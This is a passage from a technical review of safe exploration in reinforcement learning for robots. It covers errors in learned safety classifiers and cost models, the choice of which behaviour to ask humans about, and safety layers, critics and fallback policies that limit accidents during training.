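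In the constrained combination, an error also distorts the total cost used to adjust the multiplier. If the learned cost misses one in five hazardous steps at random, a robot with a cost limit of 25 can spend about 31 steps in the hazard. If the learned cost misses one hazard area entirely, raising the multiplier doesn't help, because the measured cost there is zero. False alarms make the limit stricter. If ten harmless steps count as unsafe, the robot has only 15 left for the hazard.

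### Why exploration finds the errors

Chirra and colleagues expect their cost model to make mistakes on states it was not trained on, because the policy keeps changing and reaches new states between rounds of feedback. In skill discovery, reaching new states is the purpose of training. DoDont's classifier learns from eight videos and then stays fixed, while the agent tries postures and places that none of the videos show.

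Training also favours whatever the classifier overrates. Suppose the classifier has never seen ten harmful ways to travel, and has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each. If these errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 65%. An approved way then gives more reward than the rejected ones, so the agent is likely to learn it. A similar selection effect produces the underestimated costs that MICE tries to correct.

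Errors last longer when the learned safety term underrates a safe state than when it overrates an unsafe one. The agent is drawn to overrated states, so people can see the behaviour and correct the score. It stays away from underrated states, so a method that collects feedback only on the agent's own behaviour has few chances to learn that they are safe.

### Floor colour instead of posture

Yang and colleagues saw such a failure when they reproduced DoDont with camera images as the only input. They recorded the eight videos using agents trained by FoG, and stopped training the classifier once its accuracy exceeded 97%. On Cheetah, the classifier still gave high scores to undesirable postures that were not in the videos, because it had learned to rely on the colour of the floor.

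The floor in this environment changes colour from place to place. If the upright and flipped robots in the videos cross different stretches of floor, the classifier can separate the videos by colour as well as by posture, so high accuracy doesn't rule out that it learned colour instead. A designer could check for this by showing the classifier the same posture on differently coloured ground. Removing the colour is harder when the agent also sees only images, because METRA relies on the colour to detect which way the robot is moving.

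In the task where Cheetah had to avoid one side, the classifier distinguished left from right accurately but was unsure about the first states of an episode. Yang and colleagues suspect that this hurt early exploration and that the agent never recovered. Multiplying the reward by the classifier's score may explain why. If the score is about 0.5 on both sides of the starting point, the agent earns half the full reward whether it steps towards the hazard or away from it. It can learn which side is better only by travelling beyond the uncertain area. This is probably not the whole explanation, since DoDont succeeded on Quadruped, where the first frames should be just as ambiguous.

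Relabelling the videos with CLIP, a pretrained model, did not help. Yang and colleagues used CLIP to score every frame, then moved low-scoring frames out of the "do" videos and high-scoring frames out of the "don't" videos. The classifier trained on these labels was only about 70% accurate, and Cheetah flipped more often than with the original labels. Cheetah flipped less under FoG, which also uses CLIP, than under either version of DoDont. One difference is that FoG applies CLIP directly to the states the agent visits, while DoDont's classifier is trained on CLIP's labels for a few videos, including the wrong ones, and can make further errors when the agent does something new.

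### Random errors and mistaken ratings

A classifier that relies on floor colour makes the same mistake every time the robot crosses the same ground. Errors that vary at random from step to step should do less harm, because the agent learns from many visits. Yang and colleagues tested this with FoG on Cheetah by swapping the scores 0 and 1 with probability b during training. The robot flipped over more often as b rose, but its state coverage stayed at 29 until b reached 0.5, when it fell to 26.7.

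With these swaps, good states have an average score of 1 − b and bad states an average of b. If b is 0.1, good states earn nine times as much as bad ones. If b is one third, they earn twice as much, the same ratio as when FoG gives bad states a score of 0.5, which also led to more flips. If b is 0.5, good and bad states earn the same on average, so the score provides no guidance, but the agent still receives half the exploration reward on average.

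FoG also introduces error by computing the score only for every Nth image and reusing it in between. Larger values of N led to more flips, although 10 and 20 gave similar results. An outdated score is wrong mainly around the moment the robot flips or recovers.

Luan and colleagues tested COLLIE with rating errors near the boundary between safe and hazardous ground, where people are most likely to be unsure. They replaced the correct rating with a random choice between neutral and bad within a band around the boundary. The table shows safe state coverage.

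| Width of the band | Ant North | Ant Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,333 | 362 |
| 0.5 | 1,185 | 369 |
| 1 | 1,084 | 361 |

Coverage fell by 19% in Ant North but hardly changed in Ant Range. This may be because Ant starts at the tip of the safe wedge in Ant North, so every episode begins inside the noisy band. In Ant Range, it starts 15 units from the nearest edge of the safe circle.

The test is mild, because all the errors lie close to the boundary. A mistake deep inside a hazard could do more harm, since COLLIE's weight depends only on the nearest label of each kind and correct labels farther away can't offset the error. Suppose a person rates one segment in the middle of a hazard as neutral, and the nearest bad label is 10 units away in φ's space. If all the good labels are far away, the weight at the mislabelled spot is almost 1, the same as on neutral ground, and it stays above 0.5 for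 5 units in the direction of the bad label.

Rating longer segments also makes labels less precise, because a single undesirable state makes the whole segment count as bad. Yet coverage changed little when Luan and colleagues lengthened the segments from 20 to 60 steps. With 60-step segments, it was 1,328 in Ant North and 347 in Ant Range. When they added random noise, typically about 10%, to the robot's state readings, coverage in Ant Range fell from 362 to 321, which could easily be due to chance.

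### Too few labels

With only 40 comparisons, HaSD's alignment falls to LSD's level, which is plausible for a sum with a weight of 0.2. When the learned reward carries little information, the agent still receives its full exploration reward, so it explores much as it would without guidance.

Hussonnois and colleagues also reduced the number of comparisons for α-HaSD, the version that lets a user choose the weight after training. This gave skills with a poorer range of compromises between exploration and alignment, and results varied more between runs. But even with very few comparisons, adjusting the weight changed how well the skills matched human preferences. The researchers point out that all methods based on human feedback depend on an accurate reward model, and that skill discovery makes accuracy harder to achieve because training is long and the agent can behave in many ways.

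The number of labels COLLIE needs depends on the layout. In Ant North, where the labels only need to indicate that north is safe, even ten raised average coverage far above METRA's. Ant Hole has four separate holes, which are hard to outline with a few labels. Coverage there was 766 with 10 labels, 830 with 20 and 1,149 with 40, compared with 1,179 for METRA, so guidance from ten labels reduced coverage by about a third.

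COLLIE's formula may add to the problem because it can give a state an extreme weight even far from all labels, where there is the least evidence for one. The formula compares the distances to the labels but doesn't account for whether any label is close. A state 30 units from the nearest bad label, 33 from the nearest neutral one and much farther from any good one gets a weight of about 0.05, almost as if a person had rated it bad. If the nearest neutral label is 30 units away and the nearest bad one is 33, the weight is 0.95.

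### The score as the only reward

When Yang and colleagues rewarded an agent with CLIP's score alone, it learned static postures. They attribute this to noise in the score, which followed the right overall trend on recorded episodes but fluctuated strongly from step to step.

Even a perfect score would have given the agent little reason to move. The desirable sentence in the flipping task described a robot that "is running normally", but a motionless robot in a running pose could match it. The agent also received the graded score, which barely differs between good and bad states. The experiment shows that the score can't replace the exploration reward, but not how much of the failure came from errors in the score.

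### Choosing what to ask about

Collecting labels during training can correct the errors that exploration exposes, but only after a delay. COLLIE collects five ratings every 1,000 rounds of training, which in Ant means every 1.6 million steps. With so few labels, the choice of which segments to rate matters. New data alone is also not enough, since the version of DoDont that kept learning from the agent's own exploration still failed in Ant Range.

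At each session, COLLIE draws 50 candidate segments from the agent's past behaviour. For every state in a segment, it computes

log(1 + average distance to the five nearest labelled states)

and adds up the results. It then shows a person the five segments with the highest totals, which are the ones least like anything already labelled. Luan and colleagues compared this rule with three others: random selection, a preference for states where the formula is torn between ratings, and the same novelty rule with distances measured in φ's space.

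| Selection of segments | Ant Hole | Ant North | Ant Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike labelled states | 1,149 | 1,333 | 330 |
| Random | 634 | 1,258 | 41 |
| Uncertain rating | 1,034 | 1,059 | −80 |
| Unlike labelled states, in φ's space | 951 | 1,285 | 344 |

The novelty rule clearly beat random selection in Ant Hole and Ant Range, but the difference in Ant North was small. Measuring novelty in φ's space worked about as well in two tasks and possibly worse in Ant Hole. Luan and colleagues suggest that φ may be too poorly trained early on to show which states are new.

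Asking about uncertain ratings did worse than random selection in two of the three tasks. Luan and colleagues explain that such questions refine the boundary between good and bad states but do not cover unexplored regions. COLLIE's formula makes this likely, because a state far from every label can have an extreme weight and so never appear uncertain.

Chirra and colleagues found a similar advantage for novelty in experiments that used far more feedback. Their method, RLSF, converts each state into a short binary code that similar states usually share, and counts a state as new if its code is absent from the feedback data. RLSF needed about 1,950 queries on average, so they gave the other selection methods 2,000. Choosing trajectories with uncertain predictions beat choosing at random, and making more queries early in training beat spreading them evenly, but choosing by novelty did best.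 They ran each method only three times.

Another option is to ask for more human feedback where the model has already been wrong. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) teach simulated robots to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal, by adding a learned penalty to the task reward. Their method groups similar states into clusters and measures how far the latest human feedback differed from the model's earlier predictions in each cluster. Clusters with larger errors get more of the next questions. If the average errors in three clusters are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the clusters get 12, 6 and 2 of the next 20 questions.

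Every cluster gets at least one question, so the method can also find errors in clusters where the model has done well so far. In four simulated tasks, it avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives, which included choosing states at random. But Anand and Saisubramanian assume that human feedback is always accurate. If a person gives a wrong answer, the method would count it as an error in the model and direct more questions to that cluster.

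### Erring on the side of caution

A designer can also accept errors but try to make them harmless. RLSF does this with a learned cost that tends to be too high, so in theory, keeping the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

The experiments show that this caution can lower returns and that the guarantee has limits. In a task called Car Circle, RLSF earned an average return of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run with the true cost, and violated the constraint in about 0.5% of steps. In Point Circle, it earned 36.4, compared with 45.3, and violated the constraint in 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for the best run with the true cost. The guarantee holds only under ideal conditions, which may not be met in practice.

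To recover some of the lost reward in Car Circle, Chirra and colleagues raised the cost limit by a constant δ. Larger values of δ improved performance, but the guarantee holds only if δ is no larger than the amount by which the learned cost is too high, and nobody knows that amount in advance.

Caution can also leave the classifier with hardly any safe examples to learn from. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so unsafe that almost every long segment would have contained a violation. Chirra and colleagues therefore collected feedback on every step.

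In skill discovery, a cautious designer could give a low score to any state unlike the labelled ones. For example, HaSD trains three reward networks, and the score could be the lowest of their outputs. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for an unfamiliar state, the score would be 0.2 instead of the average of 0.63. However, if the score multiplies the exploration reward, this removes most of the reward for exploring new areas. It also interferes with active queries, because COLLIE and RLSF can collect feedback only on behaviour the agent has already produced. If a low score keeps the agent out of an unfamiliar area, the score there can improve only through information from elsewhere, such as videos or a pretrained model.

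## Safety while the agent is still learning

When researchers call a method safe, they may mean that the trained agent avoids hazards or that it had few accidents while learning. A safety term in the reward mainly makes the trained agent safer, because the agent must learn from the reward before its behavior changes. Accidents during training hardly matter in a simulator, where a fall breaks nothing, but every one matters on a real robot. HaSD, SRSD, DoDont, FoG and COLLIE all trained their agents in simulators.

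### Why a reward works with a delay

Suppose a robot starts on the boundary between the safe area and the hazard and moves at random at first, spending about half its time in the hazard. If it collects 1,600 steps before its first policy update, about 800 of them are in the hazard. A larger weight or a lower safety score doesn't change this number, because the policy had not yet learned from any reward when it chose these steps.

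Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that an agent must violate a constraint often enough for the penalty to affect its earlier decisions. One update is rarely enough because the agent learns the value of each state from the states that follow it. A penalty for hitting a wall first lowers the value of the last state before the impact, then that of the state before it, and so on.

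A good reward can still reduce the total number of accidents, because an agent that learns quickly spends more of its episodes acting safely. But no reward can stop the agent from taking a particular action, whether the designer adds the safety term to the reward, multiplies the reward by it, or weights it with a Lagrange multiplier.

### Training without guidance

In some methods, such as HaSD and SRSD, safety has no influence on the reward at first because the weight of the learned term starts at 0. Hussonnois and colleagues explain that early in HaSD's training, the agent covers little ground and moves incoherently, so comparisons would be of little use for training the reward model.

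To fade in COLLIE's weight w(s), Luan and colleagues replace it in training round e with

w_e(s) = (1 − β_e) · w(s) + β_e

where β_e starts close to 1 and falls to 0. When β_e is 0.5, a hazardous state with a weight of 0.1 counts as 0.55, so entering it earns more than half the normal exploration reward. The fade softens the sudden changes in w that follow each labelling session. The larger gap is the time before any labels exist, when Ant spends a fifth of its training on the plain METRA reward.

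DoDont avoids this gap because its classifier is ready before exploration begins. But its agent still starts with an untrained policy and has to learn by trial and error which movements earn a low score.

The published results give little information about how much harm occurs in these early phases. Hussonnois and colleagues sampled 2,000 skills from the trained policies in the navigation task and 1,000 with the simulated robots. Luan and colleagues measured safe state coverage, the share of safe places, and the reward on later tasks, all for already learned skills. DoDont's coverage and FoG's flipping rates also describe sampled skills or test episodes. None of these figures measures how often a robot entered a hazard or flipped over during training.

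The *CRAX* benchmark (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tests seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated tasks. It counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25 in 128 test episodes at the end of training, so a method could exceed that limit for most of its 500 million training steps and still count as safe. The paper reports violations during training in a separate analysis.

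The number of violations during training depends on how a violation is defined. Gao and colleagues report zero constraint violations for MICE, meaning that its cost stayed within the limit, though the robot could still have taken unsafe steps.

### Where the "don't" examples come from

Learning a safety term before the agent starts training requires examples of bad behaviour. DoDont could use an existing dataset, but without one, a designer has to make a robot, or a simulation of it, behave badly on purpose.

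The agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) needs recordings that reach the goal and recordings that deliberately violate the constraints, so that it can learn where the boundary lies. Earlier researchers wrote special controllers or asked people for demonstrations. Quessy and colleagues also let an agent with an intrinsic reward collect both kinds of recording. The unguarded exploration that makes skill discovery dangerous thus provides examples for a safety term, but this makes sense only where accidents do little harm.

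Quessy and colleagues also found that too few recordings can make an agent overcautious. In one simulated navigation task, an agent that started with fewer than 125 recordings never reached the goal. Its failures shrank the region it considered safe until it expected every move to be unsafe and stayed at its starting point. Their remedy, optimistic forgetting, discards the last 25 episodes if their return was too low. With this change, 25 recordings were enough. But the discarded episodes may also contain evidence of real hazards, and Lipton and colleagues designed their fear model to prevent the loss of such evidence.

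### Feedback on imagined behaviour

Another way to get examples is to ask people about behaviour that has never happened. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) presents a method called ReQueST, which works as follows:

1. A model learns how the environment responds to actions, from random trajectories or safe demonstrations.
2. The program uses this model to generate imagined behaviour and shows it to a person.
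3. The person gives each imagined step a reward, and a network learns to predict these rewards.
4. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent enters the real environment and plans its actions using both models.

The program generates four kinds of imagined behaviour. The first includes steps on which the predictions of several reward models differ, since a label is most informative there. The second has a very high predicted reward, which exposes places where the reward model's predictions are too high. The third has a very low predicted reward, which shows the person likely hazards. The fourth is unlike anything the program has generated before.

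In a navigation task, the agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during the test. Methods that used only the agent's real behaviour gathered no information about the trap, because their agents reached the goal at once and stopped exploring. ReQueST had generated hypothetical states in and around the trap, and its agent never crashed in the test. Its agent also stayed on the road better than those of the other methods in a car racing game with camera images. In both experiments, a program took the place of the person.

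ReQueST could supply a method like DoDont with "don't" examples that no robot has to act out. However, these imagined examples are only as realistic as the model that generates them. A model trained only on safe demonstrations may predict falls badly, but collecting random trajectories instead can be dangerous. DeepMind notes that a good model is hard to obtain for camera images of complex scenes, and it tested ReQueST only in simulations with fairly simple dynamics.

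### Correcting each action

Better examples improve the reward, but the agent can still choose a dangerous action. Dalal and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and correct the action before the agent carries it out. Their safety layer monitors a physical quantity c(s), such as the temperature in a data centre or a robot's closeness to a wall, which must stay below a limit C.

Before training, a neural network learns from recorded steps how the quantity responds to actions. For each state it outputs a vector g(s) such that

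c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

During training, the policy proposes an action μ(s). If the predicted value exceeds C, the layer substitutes the closest action that keeps it at the limit:

a = μ(s) − λ · g(s), with λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s) · μ(s) − C) / (g(s) · g(s)))

When there are several limits, the layer computes λ for each and corrects only for the limit with the largest λ. This assumes that the agent is about to break at most one limit at a time.

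Suppose a robot is at position 0.85 on the way to a hazard, the limit is 0.9, and an action of 1 moves it 0.1 further. Then g is 0.1, and the proposed action of 1 would take the robot to 0.95. The formula gives λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the corrected action is 1 − 5 · 0.1 = 0.5, and the robot stops exactly at 0.9. The correction would be the same if the exploration reward tripled. In two dimensions, the layer removes only the part of the movement that points into the hazard, so a robot whose assigned direction runs diagonally towards the boundary slides along it.

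Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving its area. For comparison, they penalised other agents for coming close to the edge. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, with ten runs each. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, with no clear trend to help a designer choose a width. Agents with the safety layer had no violations in 40 runs. In the spaceship tasks, only these agents learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting the walls, which ended their episodes.

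The count of zero violations covers only the evaluation episodes that followed each training episode. It excludes the training episodes and the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that provided the data for g. Those random episodes ended early if the ball or spaceship violated a constraint. In a real plant, existing operating logs could replace the random episodes. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists the safety layer among methods that are unsafe during training, which contradicts Dalal and colleagues' results unless the random episodes count as training.

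The data used to train g have to be varied as well as accurate. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each episode, g predicted the safety signal more accurately, but the safety layer protected the agent less well.

The layer accounts for only the next step, so it suits systems in which a small correction takes effect quickly. Dalal and colleagues set C slightly inside the true limit to leave room for slowing down. A binary safety score like FoG's would be hard to use this way because it stays at 1 up to the edge of the hazard and gives no warning.

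### Critics that predict failure

Avoiding a crash can require predicting further ahead, because a car may already be going too fast to brake in time. A safety critic is a network Q(s, a) that estimates the chance of a later failure if the agent takes action a in state s. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains such a critic in a method called SQRL. Q is 1 if s is a failure. Otherwise, it is the average Q of the next state and action, multiplied by a discount factor.

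The discount gives distant failures less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in ten steps has a value of 0.35. If the failure is 29 steps away, the value is 0.047, so a filter that rejects actions with values above 0.05 would allow the action.

SQRL first trains the critic where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or with a slow-moving robot. In the actual task, it samples several actions from the policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. The critic learns from the behaviour of this filtered policy, because an unfiltered policy could follow a harmless action with a dangerous one, making the harmless action look risky.

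Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the discounted risk below the threshold throughout training on the new task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the critic is exact, that its training data cover everything the agent meets later, and that every safe state offers a safe action. Of these assumptions, exploration for novelty is most likely to violate the one about the data, because it seeks states that the data don't cover.

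In experiments, the filter reduced failures but did not eliminate them. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of cases while learning. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4, and fell about 5% of the time. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. A simulated hand dropped a cube less often with the filter than with any other method, although it learned to rotate the cube better without the filter. These figures don't include failures in the practice phase.

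The designer can also set the acceptable risk directly by changing the threshold. In the navigation task, the agent took the long way around the lava at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use no harmless practice phase. Their critic starts untrained on the task itself and receives a signal only when the agent fails, so they make it pessimistic. They train it to fit the recorded failures, and also to raise its risk estimates for actions the current policy prefers and lower them for actions in the recorded data. The critic therefore assigns high risk to actions that the policy prefers but has rarely tried.

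The program draws 100 actions from the policy. If any have an estimated risk below a threshold, it takes the least risky of those, and otherwise it takes the least risky overall. Either way, it takes the least risky of the 100, so the threshold has no effect at this step. The designer's limit on failures still matters because it also constrains policy updates through a multiplier.

In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this method had up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier safe exploration methods, and it earned similar or better rewards. The comparison included an agent with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure. Even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted probability of failure to 0, the robots failed quite often at first because the critic still made large errors. The failure rate usually took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limit. The researchers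 note that an agent that learns about danger only from its own failures has to fail a few times.

They also prove a bound on the total number of failures if the designer tightens the limit on a set schedule. The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the number of steps at most doubles it.

### SOOPER: a safe policy in reserve

An agent can avoid even the first failures if it can fall back on a policy that is already safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain such a policy from a simulator or from recorded data. It may perform poorly as long as it is cautious. Their method, SOOPER, lets a second policy learn on the real system and checks each of its actions:

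1. The learning policy proposes an action.
2. The program adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and then follows the safe policy.
3. If the total is below the limit d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy acts instead.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 12. Ignoring discounting, the program allows an action with a forecast cost of 10, because the total would be 22. If the forecast were 14, the total would be 26, so the safe policy would take over.

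The forecast comes from a learned model of the environment, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain. In practice, several neural networks predict what happens next, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. The penalty is therefore high in unfamiliar areas at first and shrinks as the robot collects data near them.

The learning policy trains inside this model, where it may try dangerous actions. An episode ends as soon as the safe policy would have to take over, and the learning policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the safe policy would still collect. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can collect more reward by itself.

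SOOPER also gives the learning policy an intrinsic reward for visiting states where the model is uncertain, and adds it to the task reward. It checks each action independently of the reward, so a large intrinsic reward can't override safety as it could if the rewards were added without a separate check.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They also prove that the average gap in reward to the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proofs assume that:

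- the noise in the environment is Gaussian;
- the dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known bounds;
- the true dynamics always lie within the model's stated uncertainty;
- the fallback policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start.

A neural network's uncertainty estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate, so the practical version needs testing. The theorem also limits only the expected cost of an episode, not the probability of entering particular states, which Wendl and colleagues leave to future work.

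The main experiments measure the highest cost at any point during training, which is the figure a user of a real robot needs. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the safe policy had trained on, SOOPER always stayed within the cost limit and did at least about as well as every other method that also stayed within it. A real remote-controlled race car then learned to reach a target behind three tyres, at 60 control steps per second. Over five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the fallback policy and stayed within the limit throughout training.

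### Exploring within a limit

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to skill discovery because its agent first explores without any task reward. The agent's intrinsic reward is the uncertainty of a learned model, and the agent may choose only policies whose worst-case cost is within the limit. It starts with a few policies known to be safe. A new policy qualifies if the worst-case cost of a known safe policy, plus a bound on how much the two policies can differ in cost, is within the limit. For example, if the limit is 25 and the known policy costs at most 15, a new policy qualifies if it can add at most 8, but not if it might add 12.

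Each episode makes the model more certain, which lowers the worst-case costs and lets more policies qualify as safe. Exploration and safety therefore support each other, since the agent has to explore to find out what else is safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to the task reward.

Under assumptions similar to SOOPER's, As and colleagues prove that this procedure is safe throughout learning. They also report significantly fewer violations on standard benchmarks for a neural-network version that can learn from camera images, though this result is weaker than the theorem. Wendl and colleagues object that the agent may perform arbitrarily badly during the first stage because it ignores the task.

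*ActSafe* restricts the choice of policies, but an exploration reward can also be paired with an ordinary cost limit. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) rewards a group of agents for varied observations under such a limit. Costs were generally about half those of the same method without a limit, and the task reward was similar. Agents with a limit but no exploration reward had slightly lower costs but performed much worse. Without that reward, the limit could make agents too cautious, and in some cases they stood still early in training to avoid collisions and ended up failing the task.

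Other methods of this kind also work through the training objective. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes an agent with two self-adjusting weights, one for the randomness of its actions and one for safety. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent controls a cart with a pole and tries to visit varied states under a constraint on the cart's position. The algorithm estimates the variety of states and the constraint violations from the agent's runs, so it can correct the policy afterwards but can't stop a particular move.

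*Guardian* (2025) instead uses an external rule that marks every action in every state as permitted or forbidden. The agent maximises reward and randomness among only the permitted actions, so it never takes a forbidden one. But the rule must be correct from the start, and designers use learned safety terms when they can't write such a rule.

In skill discovery, the method most similar to these is SASD, which Hussonnois and colleagues describe as regularising the skills with a safety critic. DoDont, FoG and COLLIE change only the reward. A designer could add an action filter to any of them so that the robot would avoid known hazards from the first episode. However, filters of this kind can make exploration arbitrarily poor, according to As and colleagues. A filter would also leave COLLIE with no segments to rate as bad, so COLLIE would need bad examples from recordings or imagined behaviour.
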